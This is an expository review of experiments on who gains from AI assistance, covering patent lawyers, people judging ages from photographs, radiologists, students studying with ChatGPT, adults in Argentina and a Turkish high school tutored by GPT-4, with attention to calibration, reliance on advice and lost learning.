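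Patent lawyers used AI for much longer in a trial by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers, who followed 133 of them at 11 US firms for three months. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), a random two-thirds of the lawyers would receive training and a specialised AI drafting tool for both their everyday work and the experiment's tasks, while the rest would work as usual. Experts would grade the drafts without knowing who had used AI.

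Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that drafts written with the tool were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90. Riva and colleagues report that junior lawyers' drafts improved more than senior lawyers' did. At the end, all the lawyers reviewed and corrected patent drafts without AI, a task known as redlining. Redlining comes close to measuring filtering, because it tests whether a person can find the faults in a finished text.

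*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that senior lawyers who had been using the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better on this task than senior lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) showed no average gain, and their scores became more spread out. So the people whose assisted work improved most did not clearly get better at spotting faults on their own. Perhaps senior lawyers learned by criticising the tool's drafts, while juniors didn't yet know enough to do so.

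In Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor warns young professionals about an "illusion of competence". The warning is reasonable, but the evidence on junior lawyers is very limited. Only 24 did the redlining task, including seven in the control group. With so few, the margin of error is about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors or lost as much. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole study, which could also have biased the results if the dropouts differed between the two groups. The study grouped lawyers by experience, not baseline performance, so it cannot show whether the weaker lawyers at each level learned less than the stronger ones.

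## Image judges and radiologists: knowing how good you are

Some people who are bad at a task know it, while others believe they are good. Sorting users into weaker and stronger puts both in the same group, although people who know they are struggling have a better reason to listen to an adviser. Two experiments, one with photographs of faces and one with chest X-rays, let researchers separate low ability from poor knowledge of one's own ability. When researchers considered the two traits together, people with low ability tended to gain more from AI, and people who judged their own ability poorly tended to gain less.

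The AI in both experiments was a predictive model, not a chatbot. It took an image and returned a probability, such as a 70% chance that the person in a photograph was over 21. Each question had a yes-or-no answer, taken from records or a panel of experts. Unlike with the business advice in Kenya, the researchers could therefore check how often people and the AI were right and how well people's confidence matched their results.

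### Measuring calibration

A well-calibrated person who claims to be 70% sure is right about 70% of the time. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC’s of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, which *Management Science* published in 2026, used a simple version of this idea. They defined ability as the share of questions a person gets right. Confidence is the probability the person gives to the answer they favour, so someone who reports a 20% chance that a face is over 21 is 80% confident that it is under 21. Then:

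calibration = −|average confidence − share of answers right|

The minus sign makes higher scores better, and zero is perfect calibration. Suppose two people each judge 65 of 100 photographs correctly. One is 68% confident on average and the other 85%, so their calibration scores are −3 and −20 percentage points. Although equally accurate, they may react differently to an AI that is right 76% of the time. The person who is 68% confident has a reason to defer to it, while the person who is 85% confident will think the AI is less accurate than they are.

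This measure shows whether people know how good they are overall, but not whether they know which of their answers are wrong. A person might be 95% sure about half the photographs and 55% sure about the rest, but get 75% of each half right. Their average confidence is also 75%, so they score a perfect zero, even though their confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right. A stricter measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. This person's error would be 20 points. The difference matters for filtering advice, because a user has to decide about one piece at a time.

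### Guessing ages from photographs

Caplin and colleagues recruited 732 US residents online and showed each of them 160 photographs, half of people aged 16 to 19 and half of people aged 23 to 26. Participants reported the probability that each person was over 21 and never learned whether they were right. The payment rule gave them the best chance of a $5 bonus if they reported honestly.

The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's estimates for 80 of the 160 photographs and the other 239 to work without AI. They told the first group that the AI was better than the average human but worse than the best, and that its probabilities were well calibrated. They scored everyone's ability and calibration on the 80 photographs that both groups judged without AI, and measured the AI's effect on the other 80. This let them compare people in the two groups who had similar baseline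 scores, which accounts for regression to the mean.

AI raised the share of right answers by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. The gain was 2.2 points smaller for each standard deviation of extra ability, and 1.4 points larger for each standard deviation of better calibration. Combining these estimates gives the predicted gain for four hypothetical people, each one standard deviation above or below average on both traits:

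| Ability | Calibration | Gain from AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | 9.7 |
| Low | Poor | 7.0 |
| High | Good | 5.4 |
| High | Poor | 2.7 |

Deferring was a good strategy for nearly everyone, because the AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. (In the formula for disagreements, r was above one half for all of these people.) Yet 68% of people with the AI did worse than if they had always copied its answer. So the main problem was that people relied on the AI too little, and overconfidence is a likely cause. Almost 80% of participants were overconfident when working alone, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

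If two overconfident people are equally accurate, the better calibrated one is also the less confident one. The result might therefore show only that modest people gain more from an AI that is better than they are. Underconfident people would provide a test, because if self-knowledge is what matters, they should also gain less than well-calibrated people of the same ability, despite their modesty. In the appendix to the published version, Caplin and colleagues report that the sample included too few underconfident people to tell.

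### Did weaker judges filter worse?

The appendix also splits the results by whether the AI was right, which few of the other experiments could do. On photographs the AI judged correctly, access to it raised people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points, from 70%. On photographs it got wrong, access lowered their accuracy by about 17 points, from 53%.

The table below uses these published estimates to calculate the share of wrong answers that the AI corrected and the share of right answers that it spoiled. Each row describes someone one standard deviation from average on the trait named and average on the other trait. Caplin and colleagues do not report these percentages themselves.

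| Person | Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | Right answers spoiled when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 47% | 32% |
| More accurate | 43% | 34% |
| Less overconfident | 54% | 36% |
| More overconfident | 37% | 29% |

Less accurate people filtered the AI's advice about as well as more accurate ones. They gained more because they had more wrong answers for the AI to correct. This is evidence against the idea that weak users are generally worse at rejecting bad advice, though the figures for cases where the AI was wrong are imprecise because there were relatively few of them. The task may also have given skilled people little chance to filter better, because a percentage beside a face contains no reasoning to check, unlike a business plan or a diagnosis written in prose.

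Confidence mattered more than ability in how much advice people took. More overconfident people resisted more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice. Because the AI was right about three times in four, they lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by resisting mistakes. The evidence that they rejected more good advice is also much stronger, since the difference in how often the AI's mistakes spoiled their answers could be due to chance.

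*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar link between confidence and resistance to advice. In that experiment, each one-point rise in people's confidence before they saw the AI's answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation. If one person had a 50% chance of switching, someone one point more confident would have about a 37% chance.

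### Removing miscalibration on paper

Caplin and colleagues also estimated how much AI would narrow the gap between people if everyone were perfectly calibrated. They fitted an equation that predicts a person's accuracy from ability, calibration and access to the AI, then changed the calibration scores in it. They did not train anyone to be better calibrated.

To measure inequality, they predicted everyone's accuracy and took the difference between the person a quarter of the way from the top and the person a quarter of the way from the bottom. This is the interquartile range, given here in percentage points:

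| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual calibration | 5.84 | 3.86 |
| Perfect calibration | 5.80 | 2.30 |

AI narrowed the gap by 34%, and would have narrowed it by 61% if people had been perfectly calibrated about their own ability. Without AI, calibration made almost no difference, since knowing how good you are doesn't help you judge a face.

The extra narrowing occurs because less able people also tended to be worse calibrated. According to the main equation, each standard deviation of ability adds 3.96 points without AI and 1.80 with it, while each standard deviation of calibration adds 0.19 without AI and 1.54 with it. Someone one standard deviation above average on both traits would therefore outscore someone one standard deviation below average on both by 2 × (3.96 + 0.19) = 8.3 points without AI and 2 × (1.80 + 1.54) = 6.7 with it. If both were perfectly calibrated, they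 would differ only in ability, and the gap with AI would be 2 × 1.80 = 3.6 points.

This calculation assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that someone who became better calibrated would gain as much from AI as people who already are. Caplin and colleagues randomised access to the AI but not calibration. Well-calibrated people might also be more careful or pay more attention to instructions, and calibration training would not necessarily teach those habits. Perfect calibration would also be hard to achieve. The 61% is best read as an estimate of how much miscalibration might be limiting AI's levelling effect, not as a forecast of what a training course would achieve.

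### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

The radiology experiment tested professionals on a task from their own work. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. The radiologists read some cases with an AI's probabilities and some without. The researchers wanted to know whether anything about a radiologist could predict who would benefit.

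Very little predicted how much a radiologist benefited from AI. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools did not, and a radiologist's error without AI did not predict it consistently. The most accurate radiologists without AI were generally still the most accurate with it, so AI did not greatly narrow the gap between them and the others.

The analysis also shows how easily regression to the mean can look like levelling. When Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's unassisted error and benefit from AI on the same patients, each extra point of error seemed to bring 0.36 points more benefit. The relationship was no longer statistically significant when they measured the two on separate sets of patients, which keeps luck on one set from affecting both measurements.

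The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When the probability it gave was within 20 points of the experts' on a scale of 0 to 100, the radiologists' error fell by an average of 0.7 points. In the rare cases where it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 17 points. So even specialists often failed to reject a badly wrong prediction.

Yu and colleagues' main measure, which they call "calibration performance", is the average distance between the radiologist's probability and the truth. This differs from calibration as Caplin and colleagues define it. Suppose two radiologists each get eight of ten yes-or-no cases right. One is always 80% sure, so the errors are 20 points on eight cases and 80 on two, an average of 32. The other is always 100% sure and averages only 20, despite being overconfident. The measure therefore depends on how extreme a radiologist's probabilities are as well as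 on ability. Yu and colleagues also measured how well radiologists ranked patients with a condition above those without it, and skill did not predict the benefit on that measure either.

### How one trait can hide the other

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who also worked on the photograph experiment, returned to the same data to study that experiment's two traits, ability and calibration. Martin used all 227 radiologists in the public dataset and, to avoid regression to the mean, left out each patient in turn when scoring them on both traits.

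The table shows how many percentage points larger or smaller the gain in accuracy from AI was for each extra standard deviation of a trait:

| Traits in the analysis | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | −0.339 | |
| Calibration alone | | −0.009 |
| Both together | −0.685 | +0.493 |

When each trait is analysed alone, calibration seems unrelated to the gain, and the estimate for accuracy just misses the usual threshold for significance. When both are analysed together, each is clearly associated with the gain, because accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated. Martin's figures imply that a radiologist one standard deviation less accurate than average was typically about 0.7 standard deviations worse calibrated. The lower accuracy goes with an extra gain of 0.685 points, but the poorer calibration goes with a reduction of about 0.7 × 0.493 = 0.35. The net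 gain is roughly 0.34 points, which matches the estimate for accuracy alone.

The larger figure, −0.685, comes from comparing radiologists whose self-knowledge is equally good. If two radiologists are both overconfident by 10 points and one is less accurate, that one must also be less confident. The figure therefore applies to an unusual group, radiologists who are less accurate and have adjusted their confidence to match. A hospital that gave AI to its least accurate radiologists without checking their calibration should expect something closer to −0.339.

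This explains much of the apparent conflict with Yu and colleagues. They looked at skill without accounting for calibration, and Martin doesn't find a significant relationship that way either. They also had fewer radiologists. In a subsample of 140, the estimates for both of Martin's traits have the same signs as in the full sample, but neither is statistically significant.

The result for calibration is less certain than the result for accuracy. Martin repeated the analysis in 15 other ways, such as with other definitions of calibration or with only part of the data. The association with calibration was always in the expected direction, but its 95% confidence interval included zero in nine of the 15 analyses, compared with three for accuracy. Martin had not registered the analysis in advance, but the photograph experiment had already suggested what to look for, which makes a chance finding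 less likely.

As with the photographs, these are associations, so they do not show that a radiologist who became better calibrated would gain another 0.493 points from AI. A radiologist who estimates probabilities carefully might also read the AI's output more carefully, and that careful reading could explain the benefit.

### Can calibration be taught?

In INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), a press release about the photograph experiment, Martin calls calibration a skill and points to earlier research in which even short interventions improved it. Some of the evidence comes from *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), experiments in which people used details such as age, education and job to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

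One of these experiments tested three ways of improving calibration in 241 people working without AI. One group had to say why their answer might be wrong before stating their confidence. Another bet coins on each answer. A third practised on 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been too confident. Giving reasons against one's answer and practising with feedback improved calibration, but betting did not. People who received no help had the worst calibration, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the two improved groups rated theirs. Poorly calibrated people may therefore see little need for training.

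In a further experiment, 117 people got advice from an AI, and about half of them also received training with feedback. When they disagreed with the AI, the trained group more often chose the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. They did not switch to the AI's answer more often overall, so the training seems to have changed when they deferred to it.

Lowering people's opinion of themselves is not enough to make them use AI advice well, and it could backfire. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), 249 people solved logic puzzles with an AI that was right on four of every six puzzles. Those who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, while those who judged themselves accurately switched in 53%. A short tutorial that exposed people's mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. Afterwards, people who had overestimated themselves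 handled disagreements better, but those who had underestimated themselves did worse, with their share of right answers falling from 73% to 55%.

The paper suggests that the tutorial made some modest people overconfident or put them off the AI by showing its errors. Regression to the mean is at least as likely an explanation. The researchers grouped people by comparing their guessed and actual scores on just six puzzles. Someone who got lucky on those six would often count as underestimating themselves, and would probably do worse on the next six with or without a tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial had no clear effect on final performance.

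Working with an AI can also change people's confidence without any lesson. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make income predictions alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also 80%. People's own accuracy stayed at about 64%, but their confidence moved towards the AI's and remained closer to it when they worked alone again. This harmed 201 of the 270, whose confidence was already above their own accuracy but below the AI's confidence, so the shift made them more overconfident. Telling people after each case whether they had been right reduced the shift.

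Everyone in that experiment worked with the AI, so some of the change could have come from growing used to the task. A later experiment provides the missing comparison. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked 300 novices to judge whether images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. Participants first practised with the right answers, then judged more images and saw an AI's prediction after each one, and finally worked alone. The AI was always the same model, right about 94% of the time, but three groups of 100 saw its output in different forms:

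| What participants saw | Fit with the AI's accuracy | Participants' calibration afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | Too cautious | Improved |
| Corrected probabilities, mostly below 10% or above 90% | Good | No such improvement |
| A plain label, cancerous or not | No probability given | No such improvement |

The cautious display worked best because the novices had started out too certain. A 94%-accurate AI whose stated confidence matches its accuracy is nearly always very sure, and someone who makes far more mistakes shouldn't be that sure. In both experiments, people's confidence seems to move towards the AI's, so the effect depends on how confident the AI is. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time and 75% confident. If their confidence moves halfway towards that of an AI that is 85% confident, it reaches 80%, and the gap between their confidence and accuracy grows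 from 10 points to 15. With an AI that is 65% confident, their confidence falls to 70% and the gap shrinks to 5 points.

The novices became more cautious in general but didn't learn which cells to be cautious about. Their ability to tell the two types of cell apart improved no more than in the other groups. This is the weakness of average calibration again, since a person can become less confident in all their answers and still not know which ones to doubt. The last phase was also in the same session and without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasted or helped anyone use AI advice.

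Showing users an overcautious AI can improve their self-knowledge, but it may lead them to ignore good advice in the meantime. Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions with an AI that sounded more certain, because they trusted it more. The researchers also reject secretly misreporting an AI's confidence, and propose keeping its true probability available and labelling any altered version as a teaching aid.

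### From a probability to a conversation

The distinction between ability and self-knowledge should carry over to chatbots, because their users also have to decide whether the AI is likely to know better than they do. The effects will probably differ in size, though. Participants in the photograph experiment knew roughly how good the AI was compared with other people, while a chatbot's user usually has to guess, and how well the chatbot compares can change from one question to the next. A chatbot also tends to express confidence through wording and tone. Li and colleagues tested only confidence stated as numbers, and they warn that confidence expressed in language may affect people differently.

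Knowing that you are bad at a task also helps less when the advice is open-ended. Someone who is bad at guessing ages can copy the AI's answer. A Kenyan shop owner who knew they were a poor judge of business ideas would still have had to choose among three to five suggestions. Knowing this might have led the owner to ask a friend or test an idea cheaply first, but it would not have shown them which suggestion was best.

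AI help may also make people worse at judging their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored about 3 points higher with AI but overestimated their performance by about 4. People in that position have a poorer idea of how much of the result was their own work, so they may be slower to notice when the AI starts giving them wrong answers.

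## Students and adults using a chatbot on unfamiliar tasks

The people who judged photographs and X-rays only had to decide how much to trust a number. A chatbot's user also has to decide what to ask, and a poor question can get an answer that is correct but useless. Weaker users could therefore benefit less even when none of the advice is wrong.

### Three days of study with ChatGPT

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves how large language models work. The students first took a 15-question test, and those who got fewer than eight right counted as novices. Everyone then had to study for at least three hours a day for three days. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the rest could use textbooks, videos, other people and anything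 else except language models. The final test had 28 multiple-choice questions. Students could bring one page of notes, and the top 10% earned an extra $150.

Students with ChatGPT scored 56% on average and those without it scored 48%, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the analysis covers only students who stayed, and 20 without ChatGPT dropped out, compared with nine who had it. If struggling students were the most likely to leave, the group without ChatGPT ended up stronger than it began, and the true benefit is larger than 8 points. The benefit is smaller if it was the busiest or most able students who left.

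Neither grades nor scores on the first test clearly predicted who gained from ChatGPT (p = 0.59 and 0.2). Anand and Idan take this to mean that traditional advantages stopped mattering, but a trial this small could easily miss a moderate difference. In their exploratory analysis, the students who knew least at the start improved most without ChatGPT, while improvement was more even among students who used it. ChatGPT may therefore have added more for students who already knew something about the subject.

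### A skill that students rated themselves

Students with more AI interaction competence gained more from ChatGPT. Anand and Idan define this competence as the ability to write precise prompts, filter and check the output, and refine it over several rounds. Novices could gain more than advanced students, but only if they were high in this competence.

The study's weak point is how it measured students' skill with chatbots. Before the study, students rated their own competence at interacting with language models in a survey. In the results section, the researchers say they inferred this competence from behaviour, but the paper describes no test of it. Since the self-rating is the only measure described, the finding is best read as showing that students who thought they were good with chatbots gained more from one.

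Self-ratings of this kind have been poor predictors of test scores and performance. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies and found a correlation of only 0.055 between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their scores on a test of it, though all three studies came from one research programme. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *GLAT*, developed a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI and gave it to 83 students, who then worked on tasks with a chatbot. Test scores predicted how well the students did, but their ratings of their own ChatGPT skills did not.

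Anand and Idan found a relationship despite using a noisy measure, which is notable because noise usually hides a real relationship and seldom creates a false one. But the self-ratings may have reflected something other than skill. Students who rated themselves highly were also somewhat more likely to prefer studying with language models, and people may work harder with a method they like. And because the students were learning about language models, those who had used them a lot started with an advantage in the subject as well as the tool.

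This competence combines asking good questions with judging the answers, so even a perfect measure of it would not settle the question of filtering. The experiment's extra arms offer a clue about which of the two skills gave novices trouble.

### A map for novices

Anand and Idan randomly divided the novices with ChatGPT into four groups. The first had the standard instructions, and the second had to study for four hours a day instead of three. The third received a map of the essential topics in a recommended order, and members of the fourth could study together. Educators call structure like the topic map "scaffolding" because it supports learners without giving them the answers.

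In the table, the last two columns show the score of someone one standard deviation below or above the arm's average.

| Novices with ChatGPT | Average score | Standard deviation | One SD below | One SD above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 38% | 22 points | 16% | 60% |
| Topic map | 45% | 14 points | 31% | 59% |
| Extra hour a day | 37% | 22 points | 15% | 59% |
| Study with peers | Not reported | Not reported | | |

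With the map, novices near the bottom scored about 15 points higher, and those near the top scored about the same. The map also seemed to help students with low self-rated competence most. Without the map, ChatGPT appears to have widened the spread of novices' scores. Anand and Idan report that it raised the standard deviation by about 47%, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 points for novices who had no ChatGPT. The map brought the spread back to roughly that level.

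If this result is real, the weakest novices mainly didn't know what to ask. The map's list of topics tells students that attention mechanisms exist and that they should ask about them, but it doesn't help them spot a false statement. Alternatively, the map may simply have shown students what would be on the test.

The result may also be due to chance. Anand and Idan do not report how many students were in any arm. If about half of the 179 had ChatGPT and half of those were novices, each of the four arms had around 11 people. A fall in the standard deviation from 22 points to 14 would need about 21 people per arm to be statistically significant by the usual test. The p-value for the rise in the average is between 0.05 and 0.10, which is weak evidence. It is also hard to reproduce, because with these averages and standard deviations an ordinary two-sided comparison would need about 40 people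 per arm to get below 0.10, and four arms of that size would include 160 of the 179 students.

Anand and Idan also recommend 60 to 90 minutes of training in prompting and checking, but no group in the experiment received any. BCG's overview of prompting did not help consultants on the business case, which is a reason for caution about this recommendation.

### A problem from the boss

Cruces and colleagues ran an online experiment in Argentina that narrowed the gap between more and less educated adults by three-quarters. Participants were 25 to 45 years old, and the less educated group had finished high school and less than half of any further course of study. Participants received an email from a fictional boss with a report attached and had to write back with a diagnosis and a solution, which took them about 10 minutes on average.

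In one version, a business runs the cafeterias at a company's two sites. Each site has 125 employees, but the North site sells fewer lunches. The boss asks whether people there are eating elsewhere and whether sales are down in general or only at certain times. A survey in the report rules out the idea that they are eating elsewhere, since about the same share of people eat in the cafeteria at both sites. A chart shows that sales at the North site drop on Fridays. A staff table explains the drop by showing that administrative employees are allowed to work from home on Fridays and that the North site has 81 of them, compared with 20 at the South site.

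A random half of the participants had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant had the report but not the boss's email, so participants had to tell it what the boss wanted to know. The share who found the root cause rose from 50% to 84% in the less educated group and from 65% to 88% in the more educated one.

The chat logs help to explain why the gap narrowed so much. Among people who used the assistant, how much of the problem they asked about accounted for about 42% of the variation in scores. The most valuable skill was therefore simply handing over the whole question, and less educated people did this just as much as more educated people. Both groups asked for help with about 61% of the task and sent about three messages.

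### Why a small gap remained

With the assistant, the more educated group still scored 0.139 standard deviations higher. Cruces and colleagues attribute this gap to the more educated group using the assistant better. More educated people gave it more guidance on how to approach the problem, and 22% of them spread the work over several substantial messages, compared with 14% of the less educated. The more educated were also less likely to paste in the AI's text as their whole answer (60% compared with 70%).

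The copying probably did little harm. Users who pasted in the assistant's text unchanged scored at least as well as those who mixed it with their own writing. The AI's work was usually good enough to hand in, as in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment.

Differences in use could explain much of the gap, since only 81% of the less educated group used the assistant, compared with 86% of the more educated group. About 11% of less educated people in the control group seem to have used some other AI against the rules, so access raised use by about 70 percentage points. Dividing the 1.242 SD effect of access by 0.70 gives about 1.8 SD as the effect of use. If 86% of the less educated group had used the assistant too, their average might have been about 0.09 SD higher, which is more than half of the remaining gap. This assumes that the people who ignored the assistant would have gained as much from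 it as those who used it. The gap could also be due to chance (p = 0.11).

### What people could explain afterwards

Immediately after the task, participants answered questions about it without the assistant. In the scenario, their boss had not read their email and wanted a brief explanation of the cause. Two multiple-choice questions then tested their understanding of the report. People who had used AI did no worse than the control group. Less educated participants did slightly better than they would have without AI (by 0.171 SD), but remained 0.200 SD behind the more educated.

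Cruces and colleagues then divided everyone with access to the assistant by how long they spent on the task and by how much of it they asked the AI about. Scores are in standard deviations above the average of the less educated control group:

| Time on the task | Help requested from the AI | Score on the task | Score afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | More | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| Shorter | More | 1.97 | 0.07 |
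| Longer | Less | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Shorter | Less | 0.55 | −0.15 |

People who got a lot of help and finished quickly handed in excellent answers but could explain little a few minutes later. Cruces and colleagues conclude that later performance was substantially higher only when heavy AI use came with high engagement, by which they mean time on the task. This holds among heavy users, but people who took longer and asked for less help also did well afterwards. Spending longer went with later scores about 0.65 SD higher among both heavy and light users, while getting more help went with scores only about 0.2 SD higher. Time and help seem to add up separately, so time mattered more than any particular combination of the two.

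This analysis was exploratory, and participants chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may have been more careful or interested to begin with. The questions were about the same case, so they tested whether people understood the answer they had sent, not whether they could solve a new problem.

### Knowledge, skill with the AI, or effort

The boss's email makes the two experiments look less contradictory. It listed the questions to answer, so everyone in Argentina started with something like the Texas novices' topic map. Passing those questions to the assistant took little skill, and the assistant did most of the remaining work. The students in Texas had to work out the questions themselves and were later tested on what they had learned, so differences in how they used a chatbot could matter more.

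The experiments had different results on whether effort helps. People in Argentina who spent longer on the task understood it much better, but novices in Texas who had to study an extra hour a day learned no more. The Texas experiment has the better design because it assigned people at random, so diligent people were not concentrated in one group. But it is very imprecise: with 11 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way. The Texas students were also already studying three hours a day, unlike people who rush through a 10-minute task. Effort probably does affect what people retain, but neither experiment proves it.

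There is better evidence that skill with AI is a trait of its own. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recounts a study by Riedl and Weidmann that estimated how well people solved problems alone and with an AI, and found that the two abilities were statistically distinct. People who were better at working out what others think and know did better with the AI but no better alone.

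Skill at using AI can be distinct from subject knowledge and still depend on it. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 graduate students who used Google's Gemini for data-analysis homework. Students with more technical experience did better when they had plenty of time, while self-reported familiarity with AI did not predict success. In the logs, experienced students wrote clearer prompts and asked for improvements such as better charts, while novices mostly asked for help when they hit an error, which may explain the difference. Everyone had AI for the homework, so the study can't show who gained most from it, but it suggests that much apparent skill with AI is knowledge of what good work looks like.

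In a larger study, people with good basic skills sometimes judged AI output badly. McCombs School of Business' *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* describes 523 early-career professionals who worked with an AI agent on tasks like those they did for clients. Half did better than the agent alone, about a quarter did about as well, and 24% did worse. Those who did worse had the same basic skills as those who did better. They criticised the AI's work, but often over irrelevant points or in ways that sent it in the wrong direction. Those who matched the agent had the weakest skills and mostly accepted what it produced. Some of the difference between the best and worst groups could be luck, since the researchers sorted people by their results. Even so, the results suggest that people can misjudge AI output by raising bad objections as well as by trusting it blindly.

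The evidence favours having both subject knowledge and skill with the AI over having either alone. Neither matters much for the quality of the work when someone else has set the questions and the AI can answer them, but users who must set their own questions need to know enough about the subject to ask about the right things. A self-rating in a small trial about AI is far too little evidence for Anand and Idan's claim that skill with AI has replaced knowledge as the deciding factor.

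Some of the skill seems teachable. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they practised writing prompts and judging a chatbot's answers. Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, while the others accepted 67%. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final answers were also modestly better.

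The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. Among the 116 pupils in the analysis, those who attended the workshop may therefore have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers also did not report whether the workshop helped weaker pupils more than stronger ones.

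## AI tutors in schools and universities

The most important outcome in education is how well students do without the AI. Teachers assign fraction problems so that students can later solve similar ones on their own, not because anyone needs the answers. A firm that needs a report, by contrast, usually cares little how much of it an AI wrote.

Correct answers from an AI tutor can harm students. A student who copies one gets a better homework mark but misses the practice, and may then do worse in the exam. The formula for disagreements leaves out this harm because it always counts accepting correct advice as a gain.

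It is hard to predict who loses most from missed practice. As a rough illustration:

marks lost in the exam = exercises handed to the AI × marks the student would have gained by doing each one

Suppose a weaker student hands 20 exercises to the AI and would have gained 1 mark from doing each one, while a stronger student hands over 10 and would have gained 3 marks from each. The weaker student relies on the AI twice as much but loses 20 marks, while the stronger student loses 30. With other numbers, the weaker student could lose more.

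### Two versions of GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested two AI tutors on nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn term of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without laptops or books. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

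The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their textbook and notes. Others also had plain GPT-4, which worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a version of GPT-4 whose prompt included the correct solution, the teachers' list of common mistakes, and an instruction never to give the full solution.

In one problem, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Plain GPT-4 would typically solve it for them. The hint-giving version had instructions to start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student thought the slope was 2, it was to warn them that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

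The table adds each estimated effect to the average score of the classes without AI:

| | No AI | Plain GPT-4 | Hint-giving GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score, without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged, with a margin of error running from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%. It removed the harm, but there is no sign that students learned more from it than from a textbook.

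Students misjudged the effect of practising with AI. Those who had used plain GPT-4 didn't think they had learned less than the other students, and those who had used the hint-giving version thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* compares students whose grades the previous year were below the median with those above it. During practice sessions, plain GPT-4 raised the weaker half's scores by about 18 percentage points and the stronger half's by 10. In the later exam, which students took without AI, having practised with GPT-4 lowered the weaker half's scores by about 4 points and the stronger half's by 7. The difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance, and there is no evidence that the weaker students' scores fell more.

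### Copying or being misled?

GPT-4 often got these problems wrong in 2023, although current models would solve them easily. Bastani and colleagues asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It answered correctly 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time and made arithmetic errors 8% of the time.

Students often followed GPT-4's advice even when it was wrong. The estimates imply that, compared with having only the textbook, access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 36 points on a problem it always got right and lowered them by 9 points on a problem where it always used a wrong method. Its arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although students should have found them easier to spot, which suggests that many were copying without reading.

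The exam results don't clearly show that GPT-4's wrong explanations misled students. If they had, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 got wrong, but the researchers found no significant sign of this. They conclude that students mainly suffered from using GPT-4 as a "crutch". The chat logs are consistent with that conclusion. In the first session, about two-thirds of students' opening messages to plain GPT-4 were either the pasted question or a request for the answer. By the fourth session, students using the hint-giving version most often opened with their own attempt.

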